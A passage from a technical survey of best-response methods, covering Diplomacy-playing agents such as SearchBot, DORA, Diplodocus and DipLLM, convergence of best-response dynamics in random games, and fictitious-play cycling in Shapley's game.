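As in Blotto, SBR tests C candidate actions against B combinations of the opponents' actions. But Blotto has a payoff straight away, whereas a Diplomacy game typically lasts about 20 rounds of movement. Anthony and colleagues therefore use a value network, a neural network that estimates each player's eventual score from the position on the board. The value of action a for player i in position s is

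$$Q_i(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi^b_{-i}}\big[V_i\big(T(s, a, a_{-i})\big)\big]$$

Here π^b is the policy that the player expects the opponents to follow, T gives the next position, which the rules determine without chance, and V_i is the network's value estimate for player i. The player looks for the best change to this turn's orders, assuming that everyone follows π^b afterwards. In training, B was 2 and C was 16, so each player ranked 16 sets of orders using estimates for 32 positions.

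Sampling candidates uniformly, as in Blotto, would not work in Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position where Austria has exactly two actions that would dislodge a strong French unit. Uniform sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries.

Anthony and colleagues therefore began with a network that imitates people. In 2019, Paquette and colleagues had trained a network called DipNet on about 150,000 human games, and it easily beat all earlier Diplomacy programs. Anthony and colleagues built an improved version and drew half of the candidates from it and the other half from the networks they were training.

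Imitation gives good candidate moves but a poor value network. Anthony and colleagues applied SBR directly to the imitation policy, using a value network trained on human games. The resulting player scored 21.8% against six copies of the imitation policy, compared with the 14.3% that seven equal players would average. Against six copies of any fully trained agent, it scored less than 2%. The researchers suggest that a network trained on human games misjudges the positions that arise when networks play each other. The training loop addresses this by retraining the value network on new games.

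### The training loop and its three versions

Each iteration of the loop, which Anthony and colleagues call best response policy iteration, has three steps:

1. Seven players play many games against each other, all choosing their orders by SBR.
2. A policy network learns to predict the orders that SBR chose, and a value network learns to predict the results of the games.
3. The new networks become a checkpoint, which later iterations can use as opponents or as a source of candidates.

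Because SBR's choices vary from one draw to the next, a network that learns to predict them ends up with a mixed strategy.

The simplest version is iterated best response (IBR). In SBR, the latest policy network supplies the opponents and any candidates that do not come from human imitation. Each new network is trained only to do well against the previous one.

The other two versions, called fictitious play policy iteration (FPPI), approximate fictitious play (FP), in which players respond to the average of past play. In FPPI-1, a single network represents that average. At the start of each training game, the program picks a past iteration at random and uses its old checkpoints to play the responses from that iteration. This is inefficient because the network keeps imitating old and possibly weak responses after stronger ones exist. The network also predicts each player's orders separately,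 so it doesn't capture which players' orders went together.

FPPI-2 trains the network to imitate only the newest response and keeps the old checkpoints as opponents. For each sampled combination of orders, SBR picks one past checkpoint at random and draws all the opponents' orders from it.

Suppose Austria holds Trieste and there are two checkpoints. In the first checkpoint, Italy attacks Trieste from Venice with German support from Tyrolia. In the second, Italy and Germany both leave Trieste alone. If Austria samples both opponents from the same checkpoint, it faces a supported attack half the time, as in the earlier games. If it samples them separately, it faces one only a quarter of the time.

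FPPI-2 can also use the newest candidates and value network against old opponents. A drawback is that the average strategy, which matters in the theory of fictitious play, is now a mixture of many networks. The published matches used only the final network.

### Results against other agents

Anthony and colleagues compared agents by playing one against six copies of another. A win scored 1, and if the game ran out of time, the surviving players shared the point equally. The table gives the single agent's average score, accurate to about half a percentage point. They trained each of their own methods five times.

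| One agent | Against six DipNet | Against six FPPI-1 | Against six IBR | Against six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three methods beat DipNet, and a single DipNet player did very badly against six of their agents. FPPI-2 did best against the trained agents, but only slightly better than IBR, which does not average over time. In Blotto, IBR with exact best responses had made no progress at all.

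Of the trained agents, FPPI-1 did best against DipNet, a human-like opponent, even though it was the weakest against the other trained agents. During training, scores against DipNet rose quickly and then levelled off, while scores against a mixed group of trained agents kept rising.

Sample size seemed to matter little. With B between 1 and 4, or C between 4 and 16, IBR scored between 17.9% and 23.2% against six DipNet agents, with no clear trend. In Blotto, a small B had led to early plateaus, but Anthony and colleagues measured distance to equilibrium there, which match scores may not reflect.

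### Steady improvement between checkpoints

An agent that always learns to beat its predecessor can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check for this, Anthony and colleagues set up a "meta-game" in which each of the seven players picks a checkpoint from a single training run to play on their behalf and receives its score. The equilibrium of this meta-game would mostly favor recent checkpoints if training brought real progress, but would spread its weight over old and new ones if training went in circles.

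Anthony and colleagues computed a quantal response equilibrium of the meta-game and recomputed it as they added later checkpoints. The equilibrium consistently put most of its weight on recent checkpoints. In matches of one checkpoint against six copies of another, nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones. This held for both IBR and FPPI-2. The FPPI-2 run had one partial exception, in which the fourth checkpoint beat its predecessors, but later checkpoints beat the fourth by a larger margin than they beat those predecessors.

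This is good evidence against cycling within these runs. However, the comparison is only between checkpoints from the same run, so it gives little information about how close the final agent is to an equilibrium.

### How exploitable the agents were

Computing an agent's true exploitability requires an exact best response. Anthony and colleagues instead used sampled best response (SBR) to find a lower bound, by having one SBR player face six copies of the agent.

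The "few-shot" exploiter used only one, two or four samples of the opponents' orders in each position. Its candidate orders came from human imitation and its value network from a separate training run, so it had little other information about its target. With four samples, it scored 26.1 percentage points above the 14.3% average against the imitation policy, compared with 18.5 against IBR and 16.7 against FPPI-2. Few-shot exploitability also fell during training.

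Stronger exploiters also used the target's own candidates and value network. The strongest won 48% of the time against six copies of a trained agent, and this kind of exploitability did not change much during training. Training thus made the agents harder to beat only for opponents who knew little about them.

Anthony and colleagues also tested the training targets, the SBR players whose choices the final networks would have learned next, and found them less exploitable than the networks. For IBR, the strongest exploiter with four samples scored 32.5 points above average against the network and 19.3 against the target. An exact best response would have been a deterministic policy and probably far more exploitable, so this result supports the idea that sampling adds useful randomness. The comparison may somewhat overstate the targets' advantage, because the published figures show each network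 at the setting where exploiters did best against it.

### What the missing control leaves open

Nobody can compute an exact best response in Diplomacy, so Anthony and colleagues could not run exact IBR for comparison. Sampling may explain why their IBR kept improving, but the human starting point, the human candidates, or the way neural networks smooth out the choices they imitate may also explain it.

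Other runs help separate these explanations. In one, an agent started from the same imitation network and trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. Its score against that network rose for about three million steps, then gradually fell. Starting from a network that imitates human play is therefore not enough by itself to produce steady improvement.

They also ran IBR without human candidates. Its score against a group of trained agents barely changed, from 16.4% to 16.0%, but its score against six DipNet agents fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, which is no better than average. The human candidates mainly preserved the agents' ability to play among human-like opponents. Anthony and colleagues report meta-games only for runs with these candidates, so it is unclear whether IBR would have improved as steadily without them.

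The final networks could still gain a lot from one more sampled best response. In a separate set of matches against six IBR networks, a single FPPI-2 network scored 15.3% on its own and 28.8% when it used a large SBR search before each move.

### Equilibrium search instead of a best response

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, an agent that also searches before each move, but for an equilibrium. It starts from a "blueprint" policy that imitates human players. On each turn it lists the blueprint's most likely actions for every player, usually five per unit, and treats the choice among them as a small game. It values each outcome by playing two or three more rounds of movement with the blueprint and then applying a value network.

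SearchBot solves this small game by regret matching. It keeps a running total of each player's regret for not having played each action. In every round, each player chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. SearchBot then updates the totals using one sampled action per opponent. With 50 actions for each of seven players, a round takes 350 evaluations, compared with about 780 billion to cover every combination. As with other low-regret methods, the players' joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

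Gray and colleagues built a second agent, BRBot, which comes closer to a controlled test of best responses. It uses the same list of actions but picks the best one on the assumption that everyone else follows the blueprint. Against six copies of the blueprint, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. The order reversed when they played each other: one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots, while one BRBot scored 11.1% against six SearchBots. A best response scores highest when its model of the opponents is right, but here the equilibrium did better when that model was wrong. Because BRBot responds to a fixed blueprint, these results do not show how iterated best responses would perform.

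SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website. It scored 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for the average human, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 world championship to play 35 games against each program, with one human facing six copies of it in each game. The humans scored 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

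SearchBot may still be exploitable. It was too slow to train an opponent against, so Gray and colleagues trained a fast imitation of it, then trained an exploiter that scored at least 42% against the imitation. The imitation is weaker than SearchBot, so this figure probably overstates how well the method would do against SearchBot itself. SearchBot also played endgames poorly, partly because none of its candidate actions could prevent a loss. SBR has the same problem when its candidates include no good action.

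SearchBot plays the strategy from the last round of regret matching, although the theory concerns the average over rounds. This last strategy is often nearly deterministic. But an opponent does not know which random samples led to it, so, as with SBR, the opponent effectively faces a mixture of all the strategies the search could have produced. For the first turn of the game, Gray and colleagues measured an exploitability of 0.0088 for the last strategy of one search and 0.0004 for the average over 1,024 searches.

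### Learning without human games

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent, DORA, without human data. It starts from random networks and learns by playing against itself. On each turn it uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among a limited set of actions and trains its networks on the result. It also searches for new actions by changing a few neighbouring units' orders in a good action, and adds the best response among these variants to the set.

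In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players. It won 87% of 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. An opponent trained specifically against DORA won 90.5% of the time, so an agent can beat top humans and still be very exploitable.

In the seven-player game, one DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, below the 14.3% average, but one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Two DORA agents from separate training runs also scored below average against each other. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% in the reverse match. If one agent were simply stronger, it should have scored above average. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria, each of which works only when most players follow it. For example, a support order is useful only if the other player makes exactly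 the move it supports.

When Bakhtin and colleagues started the same method from a policy trained to imitate humans, the agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. It worked best when its proposed actions kept coming from the human-imitation policy and training stopped early. This makes the human starting point in Anthony and colleagues' experiments look more important. It may have little to do with whether learning settles, but it strongly affects which strategy learning settles on, and therefore how well the agent plays with people.

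### Penalties for straying from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, made closeness to human play part of the players' objective. They built on a method called piKL, in which each player maximises their payoff minus a penalty for departing from a policy h that imitates humans. With penalty strength τ, the best strategy against fixed opponents is

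$$\pi(a) = \frac{h(a)\,e^{u(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b h(b)\,e^{u(b)/\tau}}$$

If h gives every action the same probability, this is the ordinary softmax response at temperature τ. Otherwise it is a softmax weighted by how often people choose each action, so as τ grows, the response approaches imitating humans instead of choosing uniformly at random.

Suppose people choose one action 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare action's expected score is 0.05 higher. At τ = 0.1, the player chooses the rare action about once for every 30 times it chooses the common one. At τ = 0.01, it chooses the rare action three times as often as the common one, and at τ = 0.0001, it practically always chooses the rare action.

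Modelling human-like opponents calls for a high τ, but strong play calls for a low one. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave the simulated players different values instead of a single one, drawing them at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 during the search on each turn. Their agent, Diplodocus, plays its own move at τ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. Its own response is therefore almost exact, and most of the softening is in its model of the other players.

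The tests included a new BRBot, trained without a penalty and against players who only imitated humans. In a mixed population of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%, DORA 13%, FPPI-2 9% and SearchBot 7%. BRBot and DORA used the same network design as Diplodocus, but FPPI-2 and SearchBot used older ones, so some of their gap with Diplodocus isn't due to the type of response.

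Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had six humans and one anonymous program. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third in the ratings among the 43 players with at least five games. BRBot averaged 23% and ranked sixth, and DORA averaged 13%. Each average comes from 50 games and has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so the tournament alone does not show that Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot or the best humans. The population matches show a much clearer gap between Diplodocus and BRBot.

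Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons why a best response to imitated humans falls short. The imitation policy makes bad moves more often than people do, so BRBot learns to expect more blunders than people make. BRBot also overfits to the quirks of that policy. Both problems come from errors in the model of the opponents, and a more exact best response would exploit those errors further.

### Language models, and where the agents stand now

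Meta's Cicero, released in 2022, plays the full game, including negotiation. It combines a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with planning based on a variant of piKL, and it reached human-level play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy rather than communication. Training used up to 448 GPUs to generate games.

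In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a pre-trained language model to learn this kind of response from far fewer games. DipNet first played games, and a piKL search computed the human-anchored response in each position. The language model then learned to reproduce that response one unit at a time, with each order depending on those already chosen. Xu and colleagues prove that choosing orders this way gives the same overall distribution as choosing them all at once.

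They also prove a bound for two-player zero-sum games, but no such guarantee exists for seven players. In the two-player case, the average strategies come within τ ln(1/h) of a Nash equilibrium, where h is the probability that the human policy gives its least likely action. With m equally likely actions, this becomes τ ln m, the same bound as for the error of a softmax response in Blotto. If people choose the least likely action once in a million times, the bound is about 0.001 at τ = 0.0001, but about 1.4 at τ = 0.1, which is larger than any possible gain in score.

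In a population of five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, although Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM used only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. In these games, neither program searched before moving, and players could not negotiate, which Cicero was built to do. A single DipLLM agent also won more than a seventh of its games against six Cicero agents that did search.

Choosing orders unit by unit and training on the piKL responses each improved the language model's score. Against six DipNet agents, it scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once without further training, and 9.9% when it chose them unit by unit. Training on the piKL responses raised this to 29.4%. SearchBot had scored about 50% against six DipNet agents using search during play, so search probably still adds a good deal, though the two sets of matches may have used different settings.

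Duffy and colleagues gave general-purpose language models the board position as text, let them negotiate, and asked them for orders, without computing any best responses. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 scored highest. But the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid.

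Prompts that urged attack raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine. These models' play is an "approximate best response" only in a loose sense, because nothing in the set-up compares the payoffs of different actions. Newer models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, so these results probably understate what language models can now do. Research on them has also moved towards negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify the tactics in players' messages and relates those tactics to success in the game.

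*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Diplomacy among the games where AI has outperformed top professionals. The human tournament supports a slightly weaker claim, that Diplodocus plays at least as well as experts. Xu and colleagues and Duffy and colleagues tested their agents only against other programs, so the 2022 games are still the best evidence of how Diplomacy agents compare with people.

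## Random games: how often taking turns at best responses ends in a cycle

Researchers chose Blotto and Diplomacy for particular reasons, so those games are weak evidence of how often best responses fail in general. One way to find out is to draw games at random. In *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022) fix the number of players and actions, draw every payoff independently from one continuous distribution, and ask whether players who take turns at exact best responses end at a pure Nash equilibrium. They compare moving in a fixed rotation with drawing a player at random for each turn. In large games that have more than two players and a pure equilibrium, players almost never reach one in a fixed rotation but almost always do in a random order.

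### Best-response graphs

A game's best-response graph has one point for each action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. An arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can get from the first to the second by switching to their best response. A pure equilibrium is a point with no arrows leading out. Players who take turns at best responses follow the arrows until they reach a pure equilibrium or end up in a cycle.

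Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution never tie, so each player has exactly one best response to each combination of the others' actions. Every action is equally likely to be that best response, which makes all best-response graphs equally likely. When Heinrich and colleagues speak of a large or small fraction of all games, they are counting each best-response graph equally.

A large random game has one pure equilibrium on average. With n players and m actions each, there are m^n profiles, and each is an equilibrium if all n players are playing a best response, which has probability 1/m^n. The number of equilibria varies from game to game and approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of large games (1/e) have no pure equilibrium. In those games some player always wants to switch actions, so play never settles, whatever order the players move in.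 The order can affect whether play reaches an equilibrium only in the other 63% of games.

### A fixed order that cycles and a random order that doesn't

Heinrich and colleagues give an example game with three players, each with two actions. Its only pure equilibrium is (1, 2, 1), where players 1 and 3 choose action 1 and player 2 chooses action 2. Play starts at (1, 1, 1), and the players move in the order 1, 2, 3.

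| Turn | Player to move | Profile after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | (2, 2, 2) |
| 4 | 1 | (2, 2, 2), no change |
| 5 | 2 | (2, 1, 2) |
| 6 | 3 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 7 | 1 | (2, 1, 1), no change |

Turn 8 is the same as turn 2, so the players repeat these six turns forever. Each time, they pass through (2, 2, 1), where player 1 could reach the equilibrium (1, 2, 1) by switching to action 1. Player 1 would like to switch, but it is always player 3's turn there. Player 1 moves only at (2, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1), where action 2 is already best.

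If the players move in a random order, they eventually reach the equilibrium. At (2, 2, 1), player 2 has no reason to move, so player 1 and player 3 are equally likely to move next, and each visit to that profile leads to the equilibrium with probability one half. The players also reach the equilibrium if they move in the fixed order 1, 3, 2. Player 3 stays put at (2, 1, 1), player 2 moves to (2, 2, 1), and player 1 moves to the equilibrium on the fourth turn.

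In a potential game, one function rises whenever any player improves their own payoff. The players therefore cannot return to an earlier profile, so taking turns at best responses cannot end in a cycle. Any order that keeps giving everyone a turn leads to an equilibrium.

### Why a fixed order fails in large games

Let q be the smallest number of combinations of the others' actions that any player can face. If everyone has m actions, q is m^(n−1). Heinrich and colleagues prove that for more than two players moving in a fixed order,

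$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{q}} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{play reaches a pure equilibrium}] \;\le\; \frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt{q}}$$

Both bounds go to 0 as q grows, so the chance of success vanishes at a rate of roughly 1/√q.

The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. A player who has just moved is playing a best response, so the new profile is an equilibrium if the other n − 1 players are also playing best responses, which has probability 1/m^(n−1), or 1/q. The search ends when a player, on their own turn, faces a combination of actions they faced on an earlier turn. They respond as they did before, the same player moves next, and everything after that repeats. This happens after a number of turns of order √q, so the players get about √q attempts, each with a 1/q chance of reaching an equilibrium.

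In a game with seven players and 21 actions each, the size that Gemp and colleagues studied, q is about 86 million and 1/√q is about 1 in 9,300. The theorem only puts the chance of success between about 1 in 100,000 and 2%, because the factors multiplying 1/√q are loose. In simulations, games with the same q had similar success rates, even when the games were small. For example, q is 100 both for three players with 10 actions each and for two players with 100 actions each, and the success rate is about 17% in both cases.

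### Random order with three or more players

When players move in random order, returning to an earlier situation does not by itself trap play in a cycle, because a different player may move next. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) gives the first proof that this is enough, for games with two actions per player. As the number of players grows, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium, given that one exists, tends to 1. Heinrich and colleagues conjectured the same for games with more actions. In their supporting simulations, the success rate quickly settled near 63% once there were at least three players.

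Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) proved much of the conjecture in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best-response arrows lead from every profile that isn't a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. When there are many players relative to the number of actions, all but an exponentially small fraction of the games with a pure equilibrium are connected. In a connected game, random-order play eventually reaches an equilibrium, because some sequence of turns always leads to one and a random order eventually produces such a sequence.

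The players don't need anyone to assign the turns. If, in every round, each player independently either best-responds or repeats their last action, with fixed probabilities, some rounds will by chance have only one player moving, which is enough to replace assigned turns. Johnston and colleagues contrast this with Hart and Mas-Colell's result that no rule in which players know only their own payoffs and the latest action profile can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The games in which such rules fail are rare among random games.

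When the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the success rate does not quite reach 1. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) prove in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* that about 1.3% of large three-player games with a pure equilibrium, and about 0.002% of four-player ones, are not connected. In most of these unconnected games, the players can still reach some other equilibrium. Their formulas imply that random-order play from a typical starting profile gets stuck in about 0.5% of large three-player games with a pure equilibrium.

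Their proof also helps to explain why two-player games are different. A line is a set of m profiles that differ only in one player's action. Every other profile on a line has an arrow to the one that is best for that player, so all the profiles on the n lines through an equilibrium lead into it. Profiles further back can reach the equilibrium only if one of these profiles is the best on another line. Each lies on n − 1 other lines and is the best on any one of them with probability 1/m, so each line leads back to about n − 1 further lines on average, which is only one line when there are two players.

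With three players that average is two. Like a family tree in which each person has two children on average, the tree of earlier lines usually keeps growing until the players can reach the equilibrium from everywhere. The tree for each of the three lines through the equilibrium dies out with probability 20%, and all three die out with probability 0.8%. With two players the average is one, and such a tree always dies out, so most starting points in a large two-player game lead somewhere other than the equilibrium.

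These theorems address whether the players reach an equilibrium, which may take very long. Johnston and colleagues expect the method with random repeats to need exponentially many rounds. Heinrich and colleagues also simulated turn orders between the two extremes, in which three players repeat a random sequence of turns forever. With longer sequences, the players reached an equilibrium more often but took more turns to do so.

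### Two players: about √(π/m)

With two players, the order makes no difference. If the same player moves twice in a row, the second move changes nothing, so a random order visits the same profiles as strict alternation and takes about twice as long. Heinrich and colleagues derive the exact probability of reaching a pure equilibrium, which for large m is close to

$$\sqrt{\pi/m}$$

For m = 66, the number of allocations in the smallest two-player Blotto game, the approximation gives a 21.8% chance of reaching a pure equilibrium, and the exact formula gives about 20.6%. For m = 1,000, the approximation gives 5.6%. Since 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, players with 66 actions each fail to reach one in about two thirds of the games that have one, and players with 1,000 actions each fail in more than nine out of ten of those games.

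In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) count the loops in which alternating best responses can end. They treat a pure equilibrium, where two actions are best responses to each other, as the shortest loop. A large game has on average one pure equilibrium, half a loop of four steps, a third of a loop of six steps, and so on. With m actions per player, the average total grows like half the natural logarithm of m, which is about 3.5 for m = 1,000. The longest loop has a length of order √m.

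So in a game with a thousand actions per player, play can end in only a few places. The formulas of Karelas and colleagues imply that about 56 of the two players' 2,000 actions lie on a loop. A theorem of Heinrich and colleagues implies that about 86% of paths in a game of this size reach their final loop within 90 moves.

The loops may also matter when players use other learning rules. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer simulated several such rules, including fictitious play and reinforcement learning, in random two-player games. According to Karelas and colleagues, the loops in a game's best-response graph predicted whether these rules converged. A separate question for softmax learning in random games is how much randomness players need to settle.

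### Better responses find what best responses miss

In large two-player random games, choosing at random among better responses, which only need to raise the payoff, is far more reliable than taking the best one, even though a pure equilibrium consists of best responses. *When "Better" is better than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) proves that as m grows, the probability that exact best responses fail to reach a pure equilibrium tends to 1, and so does the probability that better responses reach one in games that have one.

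It is harder to trap play in a set of profiles when players may take any improving move than when they take only best responses. A four-step loop traps best-response play if each of its four moves is a best response, which is why the average number of such loops in a random game is one half, however large the game is. When players may take any improving move, the set must contain every improving move from every profile in it. If it includes exactly two profiles from the same row, they must be the moving player's two best in that row, and the same goes for columns.

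The smallest trap has two rows and two columns. With m = 66, there are 2,145 pairs of actions, so each of the four conditions, one for each row and column, holds with probability 1/2,145. Such a trap could be in any of 2,145² places. On average, there is therefore less than one trap of this size per four million games.

Large traps need a different argument. From any profile that shares a row or column with an equilibrium, one player can move to the equilibrium, so no such profile can belong to a trap. Now suppose a trap has many profiles in one row. For each of them, the player who chooses rows must prefer it to the profile in the same column of the equilibrium's row, or that player could move there and leave the trap. Each of these comparisons has an even chance of going that way, so it is unlikely that all of them do.

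The argument extends to a version of sampled best response in which a player draws a few candidate actions at random, knows their exact payoffs, and switches to the best of them only if it beats the current action. Any improving action could be the best one drawn, so the player can make every move that a better-responding player can, and the same traps are the only obstacles. The less exact response helps here because it allows more moves than an exact best response does. The proof does not establish how long the search takes, and it assumes that players measure payoffs without error, which was not true of the sampled responses in Blotto and Diplomacy.

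### Payoffs with structure

Independent payoffs are an unusual assumption, because players' payoffs are related in most real games. Karelas and colleagues compare five kinds of two-player random game. Player 1's payoffs are independent draws in all five, and the kinds differ in how player 2's payoffs depend on player 1's.

| Kind of game | Player 2's payoffs | Pure equilibria, on average | All loops, on average | Longest loop |
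|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separate draws | 1 | ½ ln m | Order √m |
| Symmetric | Player 1's, with roles swapped | About 2 | ¾ ln m | Order √m |
| Antisymmetric | Minus player 1's, with roles swapped | About 1 | ½ ln m | Order √m |
| Zero-sum | Minus player 1's | Almost 0 | ½ ln m | Order √m |
| Common-interest | The same as player 1's | About m/2 | About m/2 | Equilibria only |

Zero-sum games have about as many loops as games with independent payoffs, but almost none of the loops are equilibria. When each player has ten actions, only about one zero-sum game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium. When both players have the same payoffs, every move raises the payoff for both, so best responses always end at one of many equilibria.

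A small amount of shared interest changes the two-player result. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, let the players' payoffs coincide at each profile with probability p and draw them separately otherwise. For any p above zero, best responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability as the number of actions per player, m, grows. Roughly, this is because each move ends the search with probability about p/2, whatever the value of m, while a loop takes on the order of √m moves to form. When a player moves to a best response, the payoffs there coincide with probability p. If they do, the payoff is already the highest of m draws, so it is also the other player's best with probability about one half. At p = 0.1, the search takes about 20 moves on average, so players need well over 1,000 actions before reaching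 an equilibrium is nearly certain.

Players with shared interests can still cycle if they move at the same time. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies games in which all players' payoffs follow one random potential function. With two players and enough actions, simultaneous best responses almost always end up alternating between two profiles, (a, b) and (a′, b′), and never reach an equilibrium, even though (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both equilibria. Play enters this cycle within ten rounds with 95% probability.

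When two players move simultaneously, their play splits into two separate paths. Player 1's action in odd rounds depends on player 2's in even rounds, and the reverse, so the paths never interact. Each path climbs the potential until it reaches an equilibrium. The two equilibria are usually different, and the players then cycle, combining one action from each in every round. The same thing happens in the earlier game with actions A and B, where players who start with the same action keep switching together. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that a small random disturbance to the responses would break the cycle.

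Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated games with three players and 50 actions each, and simultaneous best responses usually reached an equilibrium quickly. The same was true with four players, and when the players' payoffs were highly correlated but not identical. The researchers have no proof for more than two players. In the three-player games they also tested a softmax policy gradient method, which moves each player's probabilities gradually towards better actions. It found equilibria with slightly higher payoffs but typically needed several thousand steps, while exact best responses needed fewer than 100 when payoffs were highly correlated. Exact best responses can therefore be the better choice in games close to a potential game.

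Johnston and colleagues show that if every best-response graph is counted equally, potential games make up a vanishing share of large games with a pure equilibrium. When the actions of all but two players in a random game are fixed, the remaining two-player game contains a best-response cycle with probability at least 1/8. A large game contains many of these two-player games, and a potential game cannot have a cycle in any of them. But potential games are a standard model of traffic and other kinds of congestion, so how often a method works in random games is a poor guide to how often it works in useful ones.

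Ties are another difference. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024) show in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* that, in games with many players and two actions each, random-order best responses still reach a pure equilibrium with high probability when ties are allowed. For games with ties and more than two actions, Johnston and colleagues know of no results. Three-player Blotto is such a game, since its payoffs take only a few values and many allocations do equally well. It has pure equilibria, but the random-game theorems do not establish whether players moving in random order would reach them.

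## Shapley's game and three-player matching pennies: when averaging does not stop the cycling

Averaging over time was enough to make exact best responses work in two-player Blotto. If the averages in fictitious play (FP) converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022, *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*), but they don't always converge. Lloyd Shapley published a two-player game in 1964 in which they keep cycling, and James Jordan published a three-player one in 1993. Both games are small enough to work through by hand.

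### Shapley's game

Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match. Player 2 earns 1 if their number is one below player 1's, with 3 counting as one below 1. Everything else pays 0. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's:

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
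| **Player 1 plays 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing uniformly at random, which earns each of them 1/3 on average.

Under FP, player 1 copies whichever number player 2 has played most often, and player 2 plays one below player 1's most frequent number. Suppose both start with 1, and a player who faces a tie keeps their current action. Play then goes through long runs, each repeating a single pair of actions.

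| Run | Actions (player 1, player 2) | Who earns 1 | Rounds in the run | Player 1's average afterwards (1 / 2 / 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | Player 1 | 1 | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| 2 | (1, 3) | Player 2 | 2 | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| 3 | (3, 3) | Player 1 | 4 | 43 / 0 / 57% |
| 4 | (3, 2) | Player 2 | 7 | 21 / 0 / 79% |
| 5 | (2, 2) | Player 1 | 12 | 12 / 46 / 42% |
| 6 | (2, 1) | Player 2 | 19 | 7 / 69 / 24% |
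| 7 | (1, 1) | Player 1 | 29 | 43 / 42 / 15% |
| 8 | (1, 3) | Player 2 | 44 | 64 / 26 / 9% |
| 9 | (3, 3) | Player 1 | 66 | 41 / 17 / 42% |
| 10 | (3, 2) | Player 2 | 98 | 27 / 11 / 62% |

Run 7 repeats the actions of run 1, and the same six action pairs recur in that order forever. Longer runs alone would not prevent convergence. In rock-paper-scissors the runs also get longer, but only by a few rounds each time, so each one makes up a smaller share of the history than the one before. In Shapley's game they grow by a constant factor, so their share does not shrink toward zero.

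Run 9 shows why. It ends when player 1 has played 3 more often than 1, and at its start the 1s are ahead by 65. The 1s lead the 2s by 45, because they had overtaken them by one at the end of run 7 and run 8 added 44 more. The 2s lead the 3s by 20, because they had overtaken them by one at the end of run 5 and run 6 added 19 more. Player 1 therefore needs 66 rounds to put the 3s in front. From the fifth run on, the length of each run is the sum of the lengths of the previous run and the run three before it, plus three rounds that come from the ties and the need for a strict lead.

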